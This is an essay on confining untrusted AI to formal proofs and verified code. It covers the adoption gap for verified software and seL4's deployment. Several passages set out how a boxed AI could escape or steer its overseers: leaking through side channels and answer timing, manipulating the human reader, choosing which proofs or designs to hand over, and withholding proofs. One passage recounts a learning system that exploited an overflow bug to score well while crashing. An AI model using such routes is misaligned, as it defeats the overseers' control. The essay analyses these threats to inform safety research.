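# From verified software to changed outcomes: the adoption gap and AI confined to formal domains

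## Why confine an AI to proofs and code, and what that costs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program, a communication protocol or a hardware design does what its written description requires, in enough detail for a machine to check every step. Some AI safety researchers want to use this machine checking to get work out of an AI that nobody trusts. Under this approach, called *confinement*, the AI would produce only proofs, code and designs, a small program would check each one and accept or reject it, and the AI would have no other channel to the world.

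An old objection to confining an AI to proofs and code is that such a restricted AI is of little use. One version is that even flawless software, once the checker has accepted it, changes nothing until people buy it, fit it to the systems they already run, or require it by law. If getting them to do so takes an AI that plans and persuades in the outside world, confinement only postpones the danger.

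### A sorting routine and its proof

A program that sorts a list of numbers is small enough to serve as a complete example. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proofs, gives a routine a few lines long that sets the first number aside, sorts the rest by the same method, and then inserts the first number where it belongs. Proving the routine correct requires a *specification*, a formal statement of what it must do. For sorting, the specification has two clauses. For every list L, the output sort(L) must be in order, and it must be a permutation of L (the same numbers, each as often as before). Both clauses are needed because a program that always returns the empty list satisfies only the first, and a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies only the second.

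"In order" also needs a definition, which the chapter gives in three rules. The empty list is in order. Any list of one number is in order. A list that starts with x and then y is in order if x ≤ y and the list from y onwards is in order.

The proof is by induction and uses the lemma that inserting a number into an ordered list gives an ordered list. The empty list is already in order. Now suppose the routine puts every list of n numbers in order. Given n + 1 numbers, it orders n of them and inserts the other, so by the lemma the result is in order. The routine therefore works for lists of every length, which no amount of testing could show. A similar argument proves the permutation clause.

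When the argument is written for a proof assistant such as Coq, which the textbook uses, every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A very small program can check that it does. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for the MetaMath system that takes 300 lines of Python, runs in linear time and can check any proof in standard set theory. Finding a proof is harder, because the number of candidate texts grows exponentially with their length. Once the checker has accepted a proof, it doesn't matter who found it, even if it was an AI with unknown or hostile goals. A *verified artifact* is a program, protocol or hardware design that comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification.

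Even after a check passes, the specification may be wrong. An older edition of *Insertion Sort* discusses the importance of getting the specification right. One remedy in the textbook is to define "in order" a second way, by comparing the numbers at any two positions, and have students prove that the two definitions agree. Such cross-checks catch mistakes, but they can't show that the user wanted this order. Whatever the specification leaves out also stays unproved. For example, the chapter works out how much time and memory an insertion takes but doesn't prove those figures.

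A proof also depends on *proof assumptions* about the hardware, the compiler or the people who use the program. Bloch (2006), in *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken*, described a bug that went unnoticed for two decades in a search routine that Jon Bentley had proved correct in his book *Programming Pearls*. The routine finds the middle of a range by computing (low + high) / 2. This works for mathematical integers, but a 32-bit machine integer can't exceed 2³¹ − 1, so for arrays of about a billion elements the sum overflows and turns negative. Bloch had written the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. A machine-checked proof would have the same flaw if it modelled numbers as unbounded, as the textbook proof about sorting does.

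Users can break a proof assumption too. Many sorting routines ask the caller for a function that reports which of two elements, a and b, is larger. A popular shortcut is to return a − b, whose sign is meant to show which is larger. With 32-bit integers, this ranks 2,000,000,000 above 0, and 0 above −2,000,000,000. But the difference between the largest and smallest of these is too big for 32 bits. On ordinary machines it wraps round to about −295 million, so the function ranks 2,000,000,000 below −2,000,000,000 and the ordering is circular.

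No order is correct for a comparison like that, and in the sorting routine of glibc, a C library common on Linux systems, such a comparison could also corrupt memory. Qualys' security advisory *Nontransitive comparison functions lead to out-of-bounds read & write in glibc's qsort()* (2024) described how this could happen with a very large attacker-controlled input, though Qualys had not looked for a real program that was open to attack. The flaw went back to at least September 1992, according to the summary that Gentoo, a Linux distribution, copied into its bug tracker. In a statement that Siddhesh Poyarekar passed on to a developers' mailing list, glibc's security team held that the C standard leaves such calls undefined, so the calling applications should fix their comparison functions, though the team had also repaired the routine itself. Kindahl (2024), in *glibc qsort() vulnerability*,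 proposed such a fix for the PostgreSQL database, replacing the subtraction in its code, but PostgreSQL turned out not to use glibc's routine. Even a perfect proof of a sorting routine would protect only callers who keep to the rules.

### The dangers that confinement should remove

The case for confinement starts from what a very capable AI with bad goals could do if it had ordinary freedom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the dangers in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). His stock example is an AI with internet access that e-mails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know he is dealing with an AI to mix the results in a beaker. The AI in this example both acts in the world and influences people, and the influence is harder to cut off because it may require only text that somebody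 reads. Yudkowsky adds that overseers could not vet such an AI's plans, because a plan's effects pass through a complicated world before anyone can tell whether they are good, and an AI that outthinks its overseers will consider options they never thought of.

A confined AI can't act physically or use a network, and its output goes to a checker that applies fixed rules, not to people it could flatter or persuade. Its goals also matter much less, because people write the specification before it starts work, and the checker rejects a proof of anything else.

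Tegmark and Omohundro build a programme on this. Humans stay in charge of the specification, with AI help, while AI finds the algorithm and writes the code and the proof. They leave requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later and begin with targets they consider easy to specify: a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials, encrypted messaging that stays private, and control software for critical infrastructure. Technical progress has since been quick. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI systems' success rate at automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. On the harder task of producing code and proof together, they succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages in which programmers can write verified code. His team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal. The field is small,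 though. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* estimates that it has 10 to 100 full-time workers.

### The provability oracle

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky explores how tightly an AI must be restricted before its goals no longer matter at all. He uses a dialogue in which Alice keeps adding restrictions and Bob keeps finding holes in them. The second half is only an outline, labeled "Work in progress", but the argument is complete enough to follow.

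Alice first proposes what the literature calls an oracle, which *Risks and mitigation strategies* describes as an AI that answers questions and does not act. Bob replies that her plan is only as safe as the builders' ability to give the AI a stable goal of only answering questions, which is hard to formalise. He also argues that the restriction makes the AI less useful. A *genie*, an AI that carries out orders in the world, could protect people from other dangerous AIs. An oracle mostly couldn't, unless someone asked it for the code of a genie, and an oracle that can supply this is no easier to build safely than the genie. Bob says the lost usefulness isn't worth it if the oracle is only 0.01% safer than the genie, or 99.9% as difficult to build.

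So Alice stops relying on the AI's goals and tries to confine it instead. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that currents in the transistors affect the radio waves that leave the chamber, and that a mind much smarter than ours might find a use for them. She wraps the AI in three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the human at the other end. She proposes not telling it about humans, but he thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits the answers to a few bits. Bob says the timing of an answer also carries information, so she controls that too.

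Bob asks what anyone could do with a few bits. Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. That question again requires trusting the AI, because nobody can check the answer. Alice thinks the AI at least can't bargain with AIs that don't exist yet. Bob says it can, and claims to have proof that such coordination is possible, so any answer could be a nudge towards a future that suits a hostile AI.

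Alice's last design removes the need for trust. People choose a theorem beforehand and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms, in which nearly all ordinary mathematics can be expressed. The AI looks for a proof and sends it to a verifier. The verifier outputs 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys it. No human sees the proof. Whether the theorem has a proof doesn't depend on the AI, so a 1 gives people a fact and no message of the AI's choosing. Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work" but tells Alice that it is useless.

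Alice protests that the box could settle whether the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, is provable in ZF. When Bob asks how that would save the world, she replies that it would advance mathematics, perhaps beyond what humans could do in two hundred years. Bob answers that MIRI's researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want but not whether it is true, and that this has never lasted more than about seven days at a time. Had the box been available from the beginning, he says, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's would be ahead by only a week or a month because most of its work lies in thinking up the theorems.

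Alice also suggests letting the system propose theorems. It could show researchers the form of a "tiling agent", a design for an AI that can build successors like itself. This worries Bob more than the Moon did. The AI would be giving people the outline of a future AI along with a proof of something about it, and the outline might contain a trick that no one had thought to rule out. The proof would be valid, but the AI would have chosen what to prove, and that choice would give it many ways to influence how people build the next system.

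Yudkowsky argues that people overestimate how much safety a restriction adds, and that by the time they have added enough restrictions to make an AI really safe, it often has no obvious use left. He advises spelling out in advance how the restricted AI is supposed to save the world, because the attempt tends to show that the plan is unsafe or useless. *AGI Ruin* makes the same point with the example of a sponge, which is perfectly safe but won't stop another company from building something dangerous six months later.

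The dialogue shows this for only one path of restrictions, and Alice isn't a very tough opponent. She jumps from "which policy is better?" to "is this theorem provable?" and skips everything in between, including verified software.

### What a checked program can still carry

With software, people can fix the specification beforehand, just as Alice fixes the theorem, but they can't destroy the resulting program because they need to use it. Many programs meet any given specification, and the AI chooses which one to hand over. The sorting specification, for example, doesn't restrict running time, so the checker would accept a routine that is fast on some inputs and slow on others, in whatever pattern the AI chose.

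*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's pessimism, explains that the proof is burned because a theorem may have several proofs, and the AI could choose among them. It then proposes a way to get a full design out of the box without giving the AI that choice. People would ask for the shortest design that meets the specification and, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in dictionary order, so only one answer is correct. They can extract it through yes-or-no questions: Is there a valid design shorter than n bits? Is there one of length n that begins with 0? Is there one that begins with 01? Once the length is known, about n questions determine all n bits.

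A "no" is harder to check than a "yes". The AI can support a "yes" with an example, but a single example can't show that no valid design begins with 0. The proposal handles this with *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with modest computing power questions a powerful, untrustworthy prover, using random choices that the prover can't see. The verifier then has only a tiny probability of accepting a false claim. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems that a computer could solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long the computation took.

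The AI's one remaining freedom is to withhold proofs it could give, which lets it steer people towards the questions it prefers them to ask. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle, and a reader makes the same complaint about Yudkowsky's original in a comment under Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. The post also leaves open how much extra computation the protocol would require of the AI. In addition, the shortest program that does a job is seldom one that engineers would want to maintain.

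Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme has no such safeguard, because people use the program the AI wrote as long as it passes verification. If the AI is as strong as the one Yudkowsky has in mind, the choices that a large program's specification leaves open to it are a serious weakness. A fuller specification reduces those choices but doesn't eliminate them. With a weaker AI, a mistake in the specification is probably the bigger worry. In either case, confining an AI to verified software is less safe than the one-bit box, but it produces something that people might want.

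### Decisive contributions

Bob's standard for how useful the product must be is the "pivotal" act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines this as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, and, in more recent usage, as an event that settles a win or drastically raises the chance of one. The definition is deliberately strict because people can nearly always trace a path from a favourite project to the survival of humanity. For example, they can argue that the box proves theorems, theorems help mathematics, and mathematics helps alignment research (the study of how to give AIs the goals we intend). But many other things also help alignment research, so one more contribution makes little difference. In the page's comparison with a card game, raising the share of good aces among the aces still to come from 10% to 90% counts as pivotal, while raising the chance of a good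 ace from 50% to 51% is only "highly desirable".

A billion years is an awkward yardstick for judging software, so this section draws the distinction more modestly. A *decisive contribution* is one that by itself substantially lowers the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, as opposed to adding to general progress. A way to make the computers that hold the most dangerous AI models impossible to break into might be one, if theft of such models is a large part of the risk, but a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would not.

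Even people who like boxed AI are cautious about how much it could achieve. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* rates designing software and hardware to specification as clearly possible but probably not pivotal. It rates only nanotechnology as "clearly pivotal", and leaves open whether anyone could write the specification for it. This fits Bob's complaint that the outputs people can specify seem too weak, and that they can't specify the ones that are powerful enough.

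Yudkowsky's position has hardened. The Arbital page allows that a reader may think of a spectacularly clever use for the box, in which case MIRI would make it a high priority. *AGI Ruin* denies that any weak pivotal act exists, or any output that humans could check first and then use to save the world, arguing that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI is weaker than they are in that domain. This seems too hasty when applied to proofs. A checker lets people confirm a property of a program that they could never have written, without following how the AI found it. The argument still applies to consequences, because the proof covers the program's behaviour as specified, not what will happen in the world once people have the program.

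Others reject the demand for a single decisive act. *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues for a process that many people and institutions carry forward together. This requires more coordination but may involve less extreme risk. On that view, verified software can be a worthwhile contribution without saving the world alone, but its value then depends on what other people do with it.

Bob argues against confining an AI to proofs and code on the grounds that nobody knows which theorem to ask for. This is less of a problem with software. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that no one can get into a computer without valid credentials. That is a little too optimistic, since a stolen password is a valid credential, but the goal is clear enough to work on. Suppose a confined AI delivers such a system and the checker accepts the proof. Every vulnerable computer is still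 running its old software. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan then calls for a global industry standard, under which powerful hardware would not run code that arrives without a proof. People have to negotiate that standard, and if they hand that job to the AI too, they are asking it for open-ended action, the pursuit of a goal whose success nobody can fully state and check in advance.

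## What must happen between a valid proof and a changed outcome

A verified artifact prevents no harm until people use it. The *deployment gap* is the difference between what a verified artifact would achieve if it ran wherever it matters and what it achieves as people actually use it. Before the proof changes any outcome, several conditions have to hold:

- The proved property matters, meaning that its failure causes a good part of the harm.
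- The proof assumptions hold on the machines in question.
- Someone with the authority to do so decides to use the artifact (adoption).
- Engineers get it running in the systems that matter and keep it current (deployment).
- Attackers don't get in by another route instead.

### The conditions in practice

Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, admitted in 1995 that he had been wrong to expect programmers to embrace them. Programs had become very large and very critical, but he attributed nearly all their failures to poor requirements analysis or poor management, which proofs about code don't fix. Dougherty (2021) quotes the admission in *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, and wonders whether Hoare would say the same about today's software. A reader replies that most people who use software aren't trying to break it, so its edge cases rarely do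 much harm, whereas a machine-learning system will exploit any edge case that improves its score. The reader recalls a program that was learning to land a simulated aircraft on a carrier and, because of an overflow error, learned to crash into the deck at very high speed.

How much a proof can prevent therefore depends on the property and on who is looking for its failures. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. A proof that excludes these bugs rules out many vulnerabilities, but not necessarily the same share of break-ins, since some need only a stolen password. For other dangers, nobody can state the property that matters. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans.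 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objected in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Software with a proof of the right property can still fail in use, as the sorting routines did when callers passed them a circular comparison. Attackers can also use *side channels*, physical traces such as timing or power consumption that the proof's model of the computer leaves out.

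A firm can adopt a technology without deploying it. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) compared how many firms had acquired a new software technology with how many had deployed it, and called the difference between the two cumulative curves an *assimilation gap*. They found a significant gap for relational databases and fourth-generation programming languages, and a very pronounced one for CASE tools, which help people design and write programs. Sales figures for CASE tools would therefore have greatly overstated their use. Fichman and Kemerer expected such gaps where a technology is hard to learn or becomes more valuable as others adopt it, and verified software is often hard to learn. In a passage that Swanson reproduces, they add that a gap could be measured between any two events in the process. The deployment gap is wider than theirs because it also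 includes everyone who never acquired the artifact.

Many verified programs never reach acquisition. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that few people use it compared with OpenSSL, which has no such proof. The essay treats this low use as a separate obstacle from missing tools and the cost of proving. It also notes that deployment is never finished. A new feature can break the existing proofs or require a different specification, so software stays verified only as long as someone maintains the proof along with the code.

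Whether attackers move to another route is the hardest condition to measure. Google's threat analysts count *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. Their report, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), lists 90 for 2025, 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023. According to Paganini's summary of the report, *Google GTIG* (2026), attacks on browsers fell to historic lows, while 43 of the 90 flaws, a record share, were in enterprise technology. This shift could have happened because browsers became harder to attack and attackers went elsewhere, or because company networks became more rewarding targets, so the figures can't show how much of it is displacement.

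### Faults that wider use would not cure

A deployment gap is easy to confuse with a defect in the proof or in what the proof covers. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the problem would remain if everyone used the artifact. A deployment gap would disappear, but a wrong specification or an unproved component would still be there, on every machine.

The compression library lean-zip has faults of this kind. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the data gets smaller, because it would also hold for functions that left the data unchanged. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which another AI agent attacked the library by *fuzzing*, or running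 it on huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs. The agent didn't know that the code was verified. In about 105 million runs it found no memory errors in the library's own code, and it called the code one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

It did find two faults elsewhere. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems and used the size declared in the file without checking it. A 156-byte file with a declared size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but for n close to 2⁶⁴ the sum wraps round to a tiny number, and the program then reads in far more data than the reserved space can hold. This is almost the same mistake as the one in Bloch's search routine, but in code that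 the proofs assume to be correct. Persuading more people to install lean-zip would not have fixed either fault.

Software presented as verified is sometimes adopted even though its assurance fails. *Verification Theatre*, a preprint by Kobeissi (2026), describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries presented as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a byte-order mistake, made decryption fail in part of the messaging app Signal, so the code had reached real users. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, written by someone who worked closely on libcrux, is more favourable. It reports that a decade of projects produced bugs in wrappers and interface code but none in the large verified components. Lean-zip fits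 this account well, but libcrux does not if Kobeissi's four findings about specifications and proofs hold up.

*beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a 2025 post, uses "world-spec gap" for a wrong specification and "spec-implementation gap" for a program that departs from its specification. Both concern what the program does once it is running, so neither is a deployment gap.

### A calculation with invented numbers

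The conditions multiply, which is why a flawless proof can have a small effect. Let s be the share of incidents that the proved property would prevent, a the share of systems that run the artifact, c the share of those systems on which the proof assumptions hold, and d the share of prevented attacks that succeed by another route. If all incidents are equally harmful, the share of harm removed is

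s × a × c × (1 − d).

If s = 0.7, a = 0.3, c = 0.8 and d = 0.5, the artifact removes 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.084, or 8.4%, of the harm. These values are invented, and no one has measured these quantities for a real artifact. If every system ran the artifact, a would be 1 and, with s, c and d unchanged, it would remove 28% of the harm. The deployment gap is the difference, 19.6 percentage points, and reflects only uptake.

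The value of *a* combines adoption with deployment. If organisations that own 40% of the systems decide to use the artifact and get it running on three-quarters of those systems, *a* is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. A survey of decisions alone would give 40%.

The table gives the harm removed if one factor became perfect and the others stayed as they are.

| Factor | Invented value | Harm removed if this factor alone were perfect |
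|---|---|---|
| s, incidents the property would prevent | 0.7 | 12% |
| a, systems running the artifact | 0.3 | 28% |
| c, systems where the assumptions hold | 0.8 | 10.5% |
| d, prevented attacks that succeed another way | 0.5 | 16.8% |

An AI that only writes proofs can raise s directly, by proving more properties, and c, by proving the compiler or operating system that an earlier proof assumed was correct. If both rose to 1 and the other factors stayed the same, the artifact would remove 15% of the harm, a little over half of what full adoption alone would remove. The AI might also raise a indirectly, by making the program faster or easier to fit into existing systems. The ranking of the factors depends on the invented values, and an artifact that 90% of systems already ran would gain more from better proofs than from wider adoption.

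Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent. Systems that run the artifact would have to suffer the same kinds of incidents at the same rate as other systems, and their assumptions would have to be just as likely to hold during an attack. This is doubtful, because careful organisations may adopt first and may already have had fewer incidents. If the 30% of systems that run the artifact would have suffered only 10% of the incidents, the harm removed falls from 8.4% to 2.8%. If attackers favour those systems and they would have suffered 60% of the incidents, it rises to 16.8%.

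The value of d may also change as adoption grows. While most systems are unconverted, an attacker who fails at one can try another, and that option disappears once every system is converted. But attackers have more reason to develop a new method once the old one works nowhere. The 28% could therefore be too low or too high.

### When one unconverted system exposes the rest

The formula suits artifacts that protect each adopter separately. A hospital that installs a secure records system protects its own patients, whatever other hospitals do. But a single breach anywhere is enough to cause some harms. If twenty sites each hold a copy of the same dangerous AI model, a thief needs only one copy, so converting nineteen sites to a verified system still leaves the model open to theft at the twentieth.

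Suppose each of the twenty sites converts with probability 0.95 (another invented number), independently of the others. On average nineteen will convert, but the chance that all twenty do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To make it 90%, each site would need to convert with a probability of about 99.5%. Dependence between the sites can greatly increase the chance of full conversion. If one company runs all twenty and makes a single decision for them, that chance is 95%.

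In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian analyses what happens when separate parties choose how much effort to put into a shared system. He distinguishes three ways their efforts can combine, using the defence of a city as an example. Under *total effort*, the strength of the wall depends on the sum of everyone's work. Under *weakest link*, it depends on the wall's lowest point. Under *best shot*, the city has several walls and its defence depends only on the highest one.

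Each party i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. (This cost has nothing to do with the c in the formula above.) Its expected payoff is

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ,

where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts, and P(F) is the probability that the system works, which rises with F but by less and less. Under total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the others ride free. The system gets less effort than would be best for everyone together, because the one who works ignores what the others gain. Under weakest link, no one benefits from doing more than the laziest party does, so the party with the *lowest* ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all. Even this is the best they can expect without coordination. If everyone is doing less than that, no single party can improve matters by doing more.

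Varian concludes that when costs differ, adding parties makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. For example, let P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ be the probability that the system works at effort x, and let every party value success at 1. A party with cost c stops when one more unit of effort would gain it less than c, which happens at e⁻ˣ = c, where the system works with probability 1 − c. Ten organisations with a cost of 0.1 can therefore reach 90%. Suppose an eleventh joins that finds the work harder and has a cost of 0.5. Under total effort, it contributes nothing and reliability stays at 90%. Under weakest link, it stops at 50%, and the other ten have no reason to exceed that level.

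The two cases also need different legal remedies. Under total effort, a court or regulator can make the party that could most cheaply have prevented a failure pay for the others' losses. Under weakest link, this isn't enough in general. Varian shows that the law should instead set a standard of due care and make those who fall below it pay. A rule that every site holding a dangerous model must run verified software would be such a standard.

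Not every attacker can exploit the weakest link. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year although many have poor defences. It argues that criminals who attack a million people at once need a method that is profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may open the occasional bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs more than the accounts would yield. Each user's precautions lower the average return from such attacks, so partial adoption of a verified program does some good. But a state or a rogue AI that wants one particular model has the resources to study every site that holds it and find the weakest. The dangers that a decisive contribution would have to address are often of this kind, so 95% adoption may not be enough.

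### Theories and products

Dougherty asks whether someone who builds proof tools can do much to prevent an existential catastrophe. He distinguishes theories, the results researchers publish, from products, the software companies ship. He illustrates the difference with a story set in 2045, ten years after researchers discovered a training method called New Optimization. The method let developers build AI systems that pursue the goals they are given, and companies had products on the market within a few years. Their programmers understood how to implement the method but not why it mattered, and when an error occurred, the software silently fell back on an older, worse technique. In 2043 someone published a complete formal specification of New Optimization and showed how to certify a large program against it. Uncertified versions were already running throughout the economy, and by 2045 no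 one had done anything with the paper.

The story depends on the eight years between the method and its formal specification, and on the time the software industry takes to respond once certification is possible. If the specification had appeared after one year, a standards body could have acted before the products existed. A confined AI that is good at proofs could greatly shorten the wait for the specification, but it would not by itself make the industry respond faster.

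Dougherty says the hope that proofs will help rests on three premises: theorists will produce transformative results, companies won't automatically implement them rigorously, and an expert in verification can influence what happens. He considers the last the weakest, because in his story the expert "could push a paper, but they could not make software society adopt". A company or nonprofit could spend heavily on promoting the certified version and making its tools easier to use. But he warns that programmers' habits and tools change at a "glacial pace", perhaps too slowly if AI advances quickly.

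Dougherty puts between two-thirds and three-quarters of his probability on the answer "no". He bases this on Hoare's admission and on his own view that the most worrying failures of AI are those nobody can write a specification against, so the figure is not an estimate of how often adoption fails. Rohin Shah's summary of *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* in the Alignment Newsletter also treats the two problems separately: hardly anyone expects a usable specification of safe AI, and verification experts find it hard to change what practitioners do. A later comment under the post, apparently by Dougherty, describes his current opinion as "too confused and nuanced to write about".

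Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People will go on using learned systems for those tasks, and someone will still have to deal with their risks.

*beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* proposes proofs for infrastructure that an escaped AI would have to get through, as one layer of defence among several. This is a more modest goal than specifying safe AI. Its example is SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote computer, and comes from a researcher on controlling untrusted AI systems who remarked that "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot". Because SSH is already used almost everywhere, a proof about the existing code would require far fewer people to change what they run.

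## Why organisations do or do not buy verified software

Organisations have had more than fifteen years to adopt seL4, an operating-system kernel whose main proof was completed in July 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. It is small because it is a *microkernel*, which keeps programs apart and lets them exchange messages but leaves nearly everything else to ordinary programs that run on top of it.

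### What the proof covers and what it cost

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code does only what its formal specification allows, a property called *functional correctness*. An abstract specification describes the effect of each request that a program can make to the kernel, and a detailed one also fixes the data structures and algorithms. They proved that the detailed specification conforms to the abstract one and that the C code conforms to the detailed one. If the proof assumptions hold, no request can crash the kernel or send it into an infinite loop. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, hardware, cache management, assembly code and start-up code were correct.

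Verification also uncovered 144 bugs in the C code, beyond the 16 that testing and student projects had found before it began in earnest. Many were typos or similar slips, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

Gernot Heiser, one of the makers of *seL4*, reports that the team has since added a separate tool that proves the compiled program matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler (Heiser, 2026). The proofs still apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and they can't rule out leaks through timing.

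Published figures for the effort of verifying seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years because they count different things. Klein and colleagues put the proof at about 20 person-years, of which about 9 went into tools, libraries and other groundwork that later projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Designing and programming the kernel took another 2.2. *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that made seL4, gives about 25 for all the work, including documentation. For anyone considering verifying another kernel, the more relevant figure is the 6 person-years that Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof to take with the tools they now had.

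Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* that the proof took about 12 person-years and cost $350 per line, or roughly $3 million for 8,500 lines. The team often compares this with the cost of a demanding security certification, level 6 of the international Common Criteria scheme. Trustworthy Systems gives a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for that level, while Klein and colleagues gave $10,000. The tenfold difference casts doubt on the rule, but the proof is cheaper on either figure.

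Changes to the kernel require extra work on the proof. Klein and colleagues took a day to add a request that combined several existing ones, and adjusting the proof took less than a week of one person's time. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke properties on which much of the proof relied, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### Helicopters and cars

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a demanding test of seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional penetration testers broke into the original version and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere.

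*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how the project secured its mission computer. Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding. They first put the whole existing Linux system into a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer, running on seL4, which did not improve security by itself. They then split the system into several virtual machines with restricted communication between them, so that an intruder in one could not reach the rest. Then they rewrote the critical parts, such as the link to the ground station, to run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux, and everyone expected it to have vulnerabilities. In February 2017, with a safety pilot on board, attackers with full control of the camera's virtual machine attacked the helicopter in flight but could not affect its safe operation.

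Most of the software on that helicopter had no proof of correctness. The method works where keeping components apart is enough to secure the whole system. It helps less when security depends on the behaviour of many trusted components, or of a few very large ones.

Heiser lists other uses of seL4. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to steal a drone that ran on seL4, and nobody managed it. The kernel also runs in national security systems, and the company MEP has built it into equipment for voice communication between aircraft and the ground. The main civilian case is the Chinese carmaker NIO, which first shipped seL4 in the ONVO L60, an electric car launched in 2024.

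In a 2024 presentation to the seL4 community, NIO reported more than 600,000 vehicles with SkyOS, its in-house operating system, but many of them probably don't contain seL4. SkyOS is a family of systems, and in a presentation the year before, NIO had labelled only two of the four members it showed as based on seL4. It had been shipping other members since 2022. Gasgoo's *Onvo, How Will It Support NIO's Second Half?* reports about 64,000 deliveries of the L60 in 2025, which gives a better idea of the scale, although NIO has since put seL4 into other models too.

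NIO is an unusual buyer. According to Brecknell in *NIO announces seL4-based SkyOS operating system*, it had worked on its seL4-based system for two years before unveiling it. It also joined the seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel, at a level that includes a board seat. NIO designs both its cars and their software, so it could make the decision and carry it out itself. It introduced the full SkyOS family with a new vehicle platform, so it did not have to change its older cars. A hospital that buys its equipment and software from dozens of suppliers has none of these advantages.

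### A kernel without drivers

Heiser and colleagues concede that seL4 "is not widely deployed" more than a decade after its verification. They add that companies seem to have abandoned a number of projects after a few years.

They blame the kernel's minimalism for its limited adoption. seL4 has no file system, network software or device drivers (the programs that operate hardware such as a screen or a network card), and it leaves memory management to the programs that run on it. This keeps the kernel small enough to verify, but a company that uses it must build or find the missing parts and design a system around them. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" and says designing well for it takes deep expertise, which is rare. In most of the successful deployments, the company either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university, UNSW in Sydney.

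LionsOS, an operating system built at UNSW on top of seL4, is meant to lower this barrier. It supplies the missing services as small modules that each do one job and run as separate programs, which seL4 isolates from one another. The designer chooses the modules and fixes the permitted connections between them before the system runs, so they don't have to handle seL4's low-level access rights directly. If two programs compete for the network, for example, the designer can pick a module that serves them in turn or one that gives priority to the more important program. Linux's equivalents are far more complicated because they have to support every possible use.

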